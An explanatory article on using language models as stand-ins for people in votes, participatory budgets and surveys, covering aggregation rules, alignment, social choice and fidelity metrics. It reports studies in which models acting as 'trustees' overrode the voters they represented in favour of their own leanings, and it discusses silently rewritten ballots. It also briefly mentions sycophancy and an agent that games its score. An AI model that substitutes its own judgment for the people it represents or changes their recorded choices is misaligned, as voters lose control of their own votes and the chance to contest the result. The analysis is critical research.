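# Whether language models can represent groups of people in votes and in the division of resources

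## Collective decisions and the use of models in place of people

A collective decision turns the wishes of many people into one result that applies to all of them, such as an elected council, a law, or a list of projects for a city to fund. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the questions people are asked in such decisions. Since about 2022, researchers have tested whether the models' answers could replace people's own.

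In June 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau held a participatory budget, a vote in which residents choose which projects to fund from a fixed public budget, in this case 50,000 francs. According to the city's final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), people submitted 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot and 17 won. The winners included summer film nights at the swimming pool (10,000 francs) and a public herb garden (800 francs). The city had hoped for 5,000 voters and had posted flyers to all of its roughly 10,000 households, but only about 1,700 people voted, 1,330 of whom lived in Aarau.

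Turnout of this kind is common in participatory budgeting. The *Ideas in Action Voting Report* (2026), from Boston's Office of Participatory Budgeting, records that 4,919 people voted in the city's latest round, or 7.3 per thousand residents. The rate ranged from 18.3 per thousand in Jamaica Plain to 2.7 in South Boston, and white residents, people in their twenties and thirties and people with higher incomes were overrepresented. These comparisons are based almost entirely on people who voted online. Most of the 439 paper ballots came through community centres and groups that work with immigrants, young people and older people, so the true skew is probably a little smaller. Still, the report's summary, "Voters represented Boston residents", is hard to reconcile with its charts. Because people who vote differ from people who don't, the count favours the preferences of the groups that vote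 more.

One proposal is to have a model fill in the missing ballots. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested this on the Aarau data in *Generative AI voting*. Before the vote, the city had surveyed residents about their background, their politics and the kinds of project they favoured, and 505 of those who later voted had answered. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short description, gave it to a language model with the list of 33 projects, and had the model fill in a ballot. Because abstainers leave no ballots to compare with, the researchers used voters whose survey answers suggested weak digital skills, little interest in politics or low trust in institutions. They replaced these voters' ballots with the model's and checked whether the same projects won. These people resemble abstainers but did vote, which limits what the experiment can show. The researchers add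 that they do not advocate using AI as a substitute for people who choose to abstain.

Such an experiment uses an AI representative, a language model that answers, votes or judges in place of a particular person or group.

### Preferences, ballots and counting rules

A preference is a comparison between options, such as wanting the herb garden more than the film nights. Nobody can observe preferences directly, and a ballot's format determines how much it records about them. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared four formats for a list of 24 possible projects in Zurich. Voters could approve as many projects as they liked, approve exactly five, spread ten points over the projects, or rank their top five. Someone who loves one project and tolerates four others gives all five equal approval in the second format, but can give the favourite six of the ten points in the third.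 Aarau used points and required each voter to support at least three projects.

An aggregation rule turns individual ballots into one collective decision, often by adding them up. Rankings must first be converted into points. Yang and colleagues used the Borda count, giving five points to a voter's first choice, four to the second, and so on. When projects cost different amounts, the rule must also account for those costs, and two reasonable rules can produce different decisions from the same ballots.

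In an invented example, ten voters decide how to spend 10,000 francs. Six approve an outdoor cinema that costs 10,000, and five of those six also approve new football goals for 5,000. The other four approve only a garden for 4,000. The usual rule, which specialists call utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project first and goes down the list until the money runs out, so the cinema takes the whole budget. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, in this case 1,000 francs, to spend only on projects they support. The cinema's six supporters have only 6,000 francs between them, so it isn't funded. The five football supporters can pay for the goals and the garden's four supporters can pay for the garden, so the city builds both.

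Absent voters can change the result too. Suppose three of the people who wanted both the cinema and the goals stay at home. Under the greedy rule, the garden now leads with four votes. The cinema has three and no longer fits into the remaining money, so the goals get built with two. *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,800 participants in which greedy outcomes were highly sensitive to the share of the population that takes part.

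A distributive question asks who should get how much of something scarce. It differs from a vote because knowing what everyone wants does not settle what each person should receive. If two families both want the last available flat, their preferences are clear but do not determine who should get it. Votes can still involve distributive questions. Choosing between the greedy rule and equal shares, for example, means deciding whether four gardeners in a town of ten have a claim on part of the budget. A model that takes part in collective decisions may therefore have two quite different jobs, reporting what a person wants or judging what division would be fair, by criteria on which people disagree.

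### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) writes this as a conditional distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In its example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce an answer, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This drawing is called sampling. Because it involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

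A setting called temperature controls how much chance. The model first gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

where t is the temperature. Suppose three projects have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the program picks the top project 67 per cent of the time and the bottom one 9 per cent. At 0.5 the figures are 87 per cent and less than 2. At 2 they are 51 and 19. As t approaches zero the top project wins every time.

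If a researcher asks a model the same question 180 times and gets a variety of ballots, the variety reflects the temperature the researcher chose and is not yet evidence of differences among 180 people. In principle, the same prompt at a temperature of zero yields the same ballot all 180 times.

To tie answers to particular people, researchers mostly use personas, which are descriptions of people placed in the prompt so that the model answers as they would. Yang and colleagues built theirs from a questionnaire. One describes a university student from the north of Zurich who has a strong preference for transport projects, finds the district moderately important and does not care about cost. After the persona, the prompt lists the projects and then gives the voting instructions in the same words that the human voters received. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out personal demographic data,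 partly to avoid stereotyping. Argyle and colleagues instead wrote first-person backstories that gave ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. Neither approach changes the model itself. The same model can represent hundreds of voters because it receives a different description for each one. It has to use general patterns in its training data to fill in whatever a description omits.

Fine-tuning alters the model itself by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour, which adjusts the numerical weights that produce its probabilities. Developers do this to every chatbot before release. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes how a model first learns to predict missing or next tokens in vast quantities of text, then is trained further to hold a conversation and respect certain norms. Researchers can add a round of their own. In *Large Language Models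 and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors (2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose one from each pair. The researchers fine-tuned six models on some of these choices and tested whether the models could predict the rest. The models therefore learned from people's actual choices rather than from personas, which describe a person in words.

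### Where the idea came from

Gudiño-Rosero traces the idea of software that votes for citizens to a 2018 TED talk by César Hidalgo, a researcher who builds tools for public data. Hidalgo argued that direct democracy would fail even if voting were effortless, because no citizen has time to follow every bill. The 114th United States Congress had more than 6,000 bills before the House and more than 3,000 before the Senate. His remedy, in the transcript that circulates as Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, was a personal software agent for everyone and a senate with "as many senators as we have citizens". Users would train their agents on their reading habits or social media, choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, and either let the agent vote automatically or have it request approval before each vote.

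Hidalgo's proposal was more modest than the talk's title. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to critics, he asks only for unofficial, nonbinding experiments, and concedes that the technology of the day could not yet make competent digital twins, his term for such agents. He also had evidence of the problem from Madrid. The city let its citizens decide on 30 million euros of public investment, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes.

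Hidalgo was writing before language models could take people's place in collective decisions. Survey research later connected the models to that role. In a paper released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the backstories of real participants in American surveys and had it answer in their place. They called the result a silicon sample. GPT-3's internet training text does not represent Americans in their true proportions, so the researchers took the mix of backgrounds from a national survey and used the model only for the answers. In one test, people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans and judged that humans had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's.

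A few months later, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined how models answer when not told whom to imitate. The study put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared their answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. It used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters rather than sampled answers, which gave a full distribution of opinion for each question. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change, and assigning personas narrowed the gap only modestly. These figures describe models that are now several generations old. Later work has mostly kept the terms set by the two papers, the earlier of which treats a model as a store of many different voices,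 while this one examines whose voice comes out by default.

### Three uses and what each requires

Researchers put AI representatives to three uses, and a model that is good enough for one of them may be unfit for another.

Simulating people for research is the least demanding use. A political scientist who wants to know whether a question is worth an expensive survey can try it on a silicon sample first. The simulation has to get the overall pattern right, including which groups lean which way and how attitudes relate to one another. Argyle and colleagues say their claim does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. If the simulation misleads, the survey of real people that follows can reveal the mistake.

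Predicting missing votes is different because the predicted ballots are counted. Many wrong predictions may do no harm if the errors cancel and the same projects win, but even a few may change a close result. Outside an experiment, the predictions cannot be checked later because the absent residents never cast real ballots.

Accuracy is not the only standard for a model that makes decisions on people's behalf. Its decisions bind people or give a scarce good to one person rather than another, and those affected can reasonably want to know who authorised the model and how they could overrule it. Hidalgo's design partly addressed this by letting users correct their agents or withdraw their data at any time. Lazar and Manuali think no such arrangement is enough for formal decisions, and would keep language models well away from them.

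A researcher and a voting platform can use the same model with the same persona, and people can easily use evidence that justified the research to justify the platform. Majumdar and colleagues expect personal AI assistants to become technically able to connect to digital voting systems, and give this as a reason to study the risks now.

A model can match the people it represents in three ways. Individual fidelity is how often the model gives the same answer as the particular person it represents. Distributional fidelity is how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread in the group. Outcome fidelity is whether the collective decision is the same with AI representatives as with the people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a town favors a new bridge by 60 percent to 40, and a model answers yes for every resident. The model is right about 60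 percent of residents and its answers show no opposition, but the vote still approves the bridge, as it would have without the model.

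## Why representing people is treated as an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and moral limits. A system can fail by competently pursuing the wrong target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of CoastRunners, a racing game in which developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score. The agent collected many points by going round in circles and never finished the race.

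An AI representative can go wrong in the same way, but its goal is harder to specify than finishing a race. When a town has to divide a budget, its residents want different things, so there is no single goal that a programmer could write down. Before anyone can judge whether a model represents the town well, someone has to decide whose preferences count, how to combine them, and what happens to the people who disagree.

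Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that the way engineers build a system may limit which values they can give it. He therefore doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that they can build the system first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most total happiness. It fits less easily with rights, which protect a person even when violating them would increase the total. A system trained only to maximise a town's overall satisfaction has nothing built in to protect a small neighbourhood that loses out in every decision.

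Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. Gabriel points out that even if a system learns its values from human behaviour, someone must decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. Data about what people do also can't prove what they ought to do.

Much alignment research has avoided the difficulty by considering one person at a time. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes the field's focus on a single human operator and argues that everyone has to choose the principles together if some people are not to impose their views on the rest. Gabriel examines three ways of doing so. People could look for principles they already share for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what they would accept if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society, a thought experiment the philosopher John Rawls called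 the veil of ignorance. Or they could combine everyone's views using a voting rule. Human rights and the veil of ignorance can rule out an outrageous decision, but they can't settle whether Aarau should pay for film nights or a herb garden, so everyday choices like that depend mostly on voting.

### Whose views count, and by what rule

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies already face this problem whenever they train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people do the comparing,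 what criteria they use, how developers combine their judgments, and how those judgments relate to what the people want. Some developers replace many of the comparisons with a written list of principles, but someone still has to decide who writes the list.

The combining mostly happens out of sight. The method assumes that each answer has one true score and treats disagreement between people as noise around it. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

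P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose six people out of ten firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B. The scores that fit best differ by about 0.4. Ten people who all lean slightly towards A, and would each pick it six times in ten, produce exactly the same difference. The scores can't distinguish a divided town from an undecided one, and either way the chatbot learns to favour A. The settled view of four people has turned into noise.

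Even when votes are counted openly, the winner can depend on the voting rule, as it did with the outdoor cinema. Conitzer and colleagues give a more extreme example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. The method therefore discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

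The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only voting rule that satisfies a short list of mild-looking conditions is a dictatorship. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. The collective order of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two. Designers of voting rules usually relax the last condition, which leaves many rules to choose from. So even if AI ballots were perfect, somebody would have to pick a rule before the ballots could show what a town wants.

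A more recent survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), applies this kind of analysis to the training methods themselves and describes conditions under which they provably violate desirable properties of aggregation. It treats alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's different values, rather than as steering AI towards human values in general.

### Keeping the disagreement

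Another response is to avoid reducing the views to one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. If asked whether a town should close its centre to cars, a model could set out the range of reasonable answers. It could be steerable, answering as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would when someone asks it to. Or it could aim to match the distribution of residents' views, so that if 70 per cent of them are in favour, about 70 per cent of its answers are too.

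A range of answers includes the view of the other 30 per cent but doesn't show how many people hold it, so an opinion with three supporters looks much like one with three thousand. A steerable model can express their view, but only if whoever runs it includes shopkeepers among the personas. A matched distribution shows the right share of opponents but may attribute the opposition to the wrong people.

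Conitzer and colleagues suggest similar methods for chatbots. A voting rule that selects several winners could choose a few answers that together reflect what people think, and the chatbot could list them all. The chatbot could also give different answers on different occasions, since any fixed answer to a controversial question leaves something out. A yes-or-no vote allows neither method, because the town must either close the street or leave it open, however varied the model's answers are.

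### Whether preferences are the right target

The argument so far has assumed that representing a person means acting on their preferences. Gabriel instead lists six things an AI system could follow. These can require different actions even for a single voter, such as a resident who tells her assistant to vote for the swimming pool project.

- **Instructions:** it votes for the pool, whatever else it knows.
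- **Expressed intentions:** it notices two pool projects on the ballot and works out which one she meant.
- **Revealed preferences:** it observes that she never swims but visits the library every week, and votes for the library.
- **Informed preferences:** it votes as she would if she knew what the pool costs to run.
- **Interests:** it votes for whatever would do her most good, perhaps a clinic.
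- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do by her standards or her society's, which may mean a project for somebody else.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that behaviour isn't enough evidence, even though it looks like the most objective kind on this list and much of the technology relies on it. People click on links that do them no good and don't reflect what they value.

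Gabriel gives three reasons for distrusting preferences. People want things that harm them, because of addiction, ignorance or impatience. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for very little. A neighbourhood that the city has neglected for decades, for example, might request a bench when it needs a clinic. A system that accurately added up such requests would prolong the neglect.

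In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

Every alternative depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. Using informed preferences requires guessing what a person would think if they knew more, and, as Gabriel says, a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are easier to agree on, since most people accept that health, shelter and education make a life go better, but that agreement doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. A standard suited to the role helps only once people agree on what the role is, and people have disagreed about the role of a representative for centuries.

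### Delegates and trustees

A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee uses their own judgment about what would serve those people. The politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the electors of Bristol in 1774: "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Most studies of AI representatives implicitly treat the model as a delegate, because they score it by how often it matches the answers people gave. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model acts as a trustee instead.

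The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then produced each person's votes on a set of proposals: GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and smaller Claude Haiku. Ten of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on another five, which included fluoride in tap water and compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren. Every proposal also appeared in a reversed wording, to catch models that would agree with any proposal. The researchers also asked each model for its own view without a biography, which they called its default.

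In the delegate role, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee role it never chose a vote directly. It estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. One version asked for scores for six successive five-year periods and discounted the later ones:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + δ⁵u₅

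The closer the discount factor δ is to 1, the more the distant future matters. The other version asked for just a short-term and a long-term score and combined them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

U = (1 − w) · u_short + w · u_long

In both, the vote is yes if U is higher when the proposal passes.

Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican manager at an arts organisation who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and going without it at 75 and 50. The totals are equal when both terms have the same weight, so giving the long term any more weight changes Maria's vote from no to yes.

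Sometimes something other than time makes the difference. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. When asked how she would fare, it scored the pension higher in both the short term (85 against 50) and the long term (90 against 40), so no value of w makes her vote against it. Her vote changed because the question changed from what she would choose to what would benefit her.

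When most of the weight was on the long term, votes on the expert issues generally moved closer to the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent of profiles to nearly all of them. On the contested issues, votes moved towards the models' own defaults, which mostly leaned liberal. Agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet, from 65 to 78 for Claude Haiku, from 63 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 62 to 73 for GPT-4o mini. In Claude Haiku's votes, more immigration went from losing with 46 per cent support to winning with 92 per cent.

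Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and biased ones, but the evidence for the bias is stronger. On the issues with expert opinions for comparison, the models' defaults almost always matched the experts already, so a drift towards the default would look like improved judgment even if the model had reasoned no better. Distinguishing improved judgment from drift would require issues on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

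The reversed wordings also undermine some of the results from the smaller models. GPT-4o mini's trustee scores favoured allowing genetically modified ingredients in food for all 100 profiles, but also favoured banning them for 97 of those profiles. The larger models were steadier. When the proposal was to reduce immigration, GPT-4o's default was to vote against it, and its agreement with that default still rose from 70 to 93 per cent.

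Most of the change came from particular groups. On contested issues, the votes of Republican profiles agreed with the models' defaults 19 per cent of the time under the delegate and 62 per cent under the trustee. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over $100,000. In effect, the trustee mostly overruled people who disagreed with it. Human trustees in a chamber would also overrule their constituents, but in different directions. One model's leaning pushed a whole electorate the same way, so the errors don't cancel out when the votes are counted.

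Because the voters are invented, nobody knows whether the delegate was right about them. The prediction that Margaret would reject a pension rests largely on her being a Republican. If the delegate exaggerates how much Republicans differ from everyone else, then in some cases where the trustee seems to overrule a voter, it is only correcting the delegate's stereotype.

Fulay and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. In their view, a sycophantic model gives too much weight to a user's immediate wish for approval and too little to the user's longer-term interest in the truth. The comparison works for an assistant giving advice. If a user asks whether fluoride is dangerous and the model says yes because the user seems worried, the user is worse off. But a delegate that votes against fluoride on that user's behalf is accurately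 reporting the user's opinion, even though the opinion may be mistaken. A less sycophantic model could therefore still cast that vote and also tell the user what the evidence shows.

### A bias that some models reproduced

A trustee replaces a voter's choice with what it judges better for them. A model told only to imitate people can also depart from their choices. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compared elections in human groups with simulations of the same groups.

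The human part of the study had 748 participants in groups of four, each with two men and two people who were not men. The groups worked on *Lost at Sea*, a survival exercise in which earlier studies had found that people choose too many male leaders. After a discussion, each member rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one of them with ranked ballots. The leader's score on a further task affected everyone's bonus. Every member also did that task individually, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice. In 88 groups, members could see one another's names, avatars and pronouns, while in the other 99 they appeared as animals such as Bear or Cat.

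Men did not perform significantly better than women at the task, but they were more willing to lead. In the groups with visible names, men's average willingness rating was 6.7 and women's was 5.5. Those groups elected a man 57 times out of 88, and the leaders they chose scored on average 14.5 per cent below the best member. Qian and colleagues split this loss into cases where the best member wasn't willing enough to become a candidate (5.0 points) and cases where the best member stood and lost (9.5 points). Groups that used animal names elected a man 54 times out of 99, and their loss from rejecting the best candidate fell to 4.2 points. Hiding identities made the voting fairer and the results better, but it did not make capable people more willing to stand.

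For the simulations, the researchers gave each model a participant's demographic details and survey answers, along with the transcript of the real group's discussion. The model then rated, voted and did the task in that person's place. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, all small models from spring 2025. Where identities were visible, Gemini's groups chose the same leader as the humans 46 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and their leaders fell 10.7 per cent short of the best member. GPT's groups also matched the humans more often than chance, and their leaders fell 8.0 per cent short. Claude's groups did not match the humans more often than chance, but their leaders fell only 2.0 per cent short. Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT mirrors, because they reproduce human choices along with their biases, and Claude a mask, because it hides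 the biases behind better choices.

The labels "mirror" and "mask" don't fit the results neatly. With identities visible, Gemini's groups elected 54 men out of 88, Claude's elected 50, and GPT's elected 44, exactly half. GPT, the supposed mirror, therefore showed no preference for men, while Claude, the supposed mask, showed a slight one. Claude's small loss may also be partly due to how its simulated members did the task, since almost any leader is a good choice when nearly everyone ties for best. The simulated members' scores varied less than half as much as the humans' scores, and men and others shared the top score in 82 of the 88 groups.

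Claude's groups also reacted to hidden identities in the opposite way from the human groups. With identities hidden, they elected men in 72 out of 99 cases, compared with 54 for the human groups. Each simulated member's prompt still included its own gender but not the others', and those playing men rated themselves much more willing to lead. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude may correct for bias when identities are visible and stop when they are hidden. When the researchers removed all personal details from the prompts, the preference for men largely disappeared, but so did any match with the leaders the humans had chosen.

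Gemma 3, an open model from Google that the researchers tested separately, instead added a gender difference that was absent among the real people. Its simulated men scored clearly higher on the task than its other simulated members (4.2 against 3.7 with identities visible).

### Whether a faithful representative should reproduce a prejudice

The argument for reproducing prejudice is strong in research, because a simulation that behaves better than people is useless for finding out what people will do. A company might, for example, want to know whether hiding names would improve how its teams choose leaders. The human experiment suggests that it would, and so does Gemini's simulation, in which the loss fell from 10.7 to 9.3 per cent. Claude's simulation suggests that there is hardly a problem to begin with and that hiding names makes it worse.

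When the model's answers count as votes, the argument for reproducing prejudice is that voters should be treated equally. Officials count every ballot, whatever the motive behind it. A model that filters out bad motives would alter some residents' votes, and the trustee experiment suggests whose votes it would alter most. Gabriel's point about preferences that concern other people supports the opposite view. A resident who opposes a playground because immigrant families would use it wants those families to have less, and they have done nothing that would oblige them to accept that. As long as both arguments assume that the voter really holds the prejudice, neither defeats the other.

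That assumption is often doubtful. A model that fills the gaps in a persona can attribute a common prejudice to a woman who has never shared it. In the leadership experiment, the simulated men volunteered more readily than the others, as real men do on average, but an accurate average doesn't help an eager woman or a reluctant man. Gemma's simulated men also had an advantage that the real men lacked. A delegate can defend reproducing a person's bias only with evidence from that person, such as their past choices.

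What the voter was trying to achieve also matters. Participants in the leadership experiment stood to earn more if their leader did well, so passing over the best candidate worked against their own goal. A representative that picked the best candidate would have served that goal, even though it would have failed to predict their votes. The resident who objects to the playground has made no such mistake. More information about the project wouldn't change the resident's vote, and a model that changed it would be substituting its own values for the resident's.

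Democracies mostly deal with such votes by using rights to limit what a majority may decide, without changing the ballots. The same rights could limit what AI representatives decide. Fulay and colleagues ask that any move towards trusteeship be explicit to users, which rules out silently correcting their votes. If a council votes to keep immigrant families out of a playground, the families can challenge the decision in court and get a ruling with reasons. But if a model has quietly rewritten the ballots beforehand, the voters it overruled have no decision to appeal and may never learn that their votes were changed.

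## How faithfulness is defined and measured

Researchers can check whether a model has changed people's votes as long as those people also voted themselves. The same models can rank differently on individual, distributional and outcome fidelity.

Suppose 100 people vote on closing a street to cars. 55 say yes and 45 say no, so the street closes. Three models predict the votes:

| Model | Mistakes | Correct predictions | Predicted vote (yes to no) | Result |
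|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Predicts yes for everyone | 55 | 100 to 0 | Closes |
| B | Predicts no for 20 yes voters | 80 | 35 to 65 | Stays open |
| C | Predicts no for 20 yes voters and yes for 20 no voters | 60 | 55 to 45 | Closes |

Model B has by far the best individual fidelity, but it is the only model that gets the decision wrong, because its mistakes all go in the same direction. Model C makes twice as many mistakes, but they cancel out, so it gets the decision right. Its distributional fidelity is perfect, and a council could not tell from its totals that 40 people's votes are the opposite of what they wanted. Model A also gets the decision right, but a council that saw only its output would think nobody opposed the closure.

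### Accuracy and what to compare it with

The simplest measure of individual fidelity is pointwise accuracy, the share of the model's answers that match the person's own:

Acc_p = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the person's answer, ŷᵢ is the model's, N is the number of answers, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Model C scores 60/100, or 60 per cent. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, a study of how models judge the division of goods, add modal accuracy. This is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is also the people's:

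Acc_m = (1/K) Σₖ 1[mode(ŷₖ) = mode(yₖ)]

where K is the number of questions. In their example, three people out of four find their share acceptable, and the model answers "acceptable" all four times. Its pointwise accuracy is 75 per cent and its modal accuracy is 100 per cent. Modal accuracy therefore can't reveal that a model has erased a minority. The gap can be large in practice: Phi-4, a small open model, scored 67 per cent on the pointwise measure in their tests and 82 per cent on the modal one.

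An accuracy figure also needs a baseline, because a model can score well without any information about the people it represents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. Random guessing would match 35 per cent of their answers, and always choosing the most common answer would match 59.3 per cent. A model with 60 per cent accuracy on those questions would therefore do barely better than one that gave everyone the same answers.

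Few studies make this comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models in place of people. Of these, 35 compared only average answers, 11 compared distributions, and six compared the model with each participant across several questions. None of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer for everyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* made that comparison on four public datasets, with predictions from several models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4.1. Predicting the average was more accurate every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison favours the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question, which a model replacing a survey would not have.

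Their solution is to subtract the average before comparing. Suppose residents rate a herb garden at 60 out of 100 on average. Anna rates it 90, and the model predicts 65 for her. She is 30 points above the average, but the model puts her only 5 above it. The measure is the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations, taken over all people and questions:

R² = corr(yᵢⱼ − mⱼ, ŷᵢⱼ − mⱼ)²

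where yᵢⱼ is person i's answer to question j, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's prediction, and mⱼ is the average human answer to the question. It runs from 0 to 1. A model could score 1 even if it predicted every deviation at a sixth of its true size, so the measure tests whether the model can tell people apart rather than whether its numbers are right.

In a collection of survey experiments with about 1,700 participants, GPT-4.1 scored 0.044, even with a full record of each person's earlier survey answers. That score is low but not due to chance, since it fell below 0.0004 in all 10,000 trials in which the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. Shuffling predictions within a question doesn't change their average or spread, so a study that measures only averages and distributions can't detect it.

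### Comparing ballots and rankings

In a participatory budget, each ballot lists several projects, and a model may get some of them right. Yang and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a voter and a model each choose five projects and agree on three, they have chosen seven different projects between them, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Two ballots of five projects drawn at random from Zurich's 24 would score about 0.13 on average. The measure is harder to interpret when ballots differ in length. A model that approves all three of a voter's projects and nine others scores only 0.25. Yang and colleagues also use 1 − J to measure how varied votes are. It is 0 for identical ballots and 1 for ballots with nothing in common.

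To compare the collective rankings that come out of the count, they use Kendall's tau:

τ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ sgn(xᵢ − xⱼ) · sgn(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Here n is the number of projects, xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of project i in the two rankings, and sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each pair of projects therefore adds 1 to the total if both rankings put the two projects in the same order and subtracts 1 if they don't. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

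Suppose residents rank the cinema first, then the football goals, the garden and the benches, and a model's ballots produce the same ranking with the goals and the garden swapped. Five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the model had swapped the garden and the benches instead, tau would also be 0.67. But if the town can afford only the top two projects, only the first swap changes what gets built. To measure outcome fidelity, researchers have to apply the aggregation rule to both sets of ballots and compare the winners.

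### Comparing distributions

For answers on a scale, such as oppose, neutral and support, Park and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. For ordered answers it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

D(P, Q) = Σₖ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

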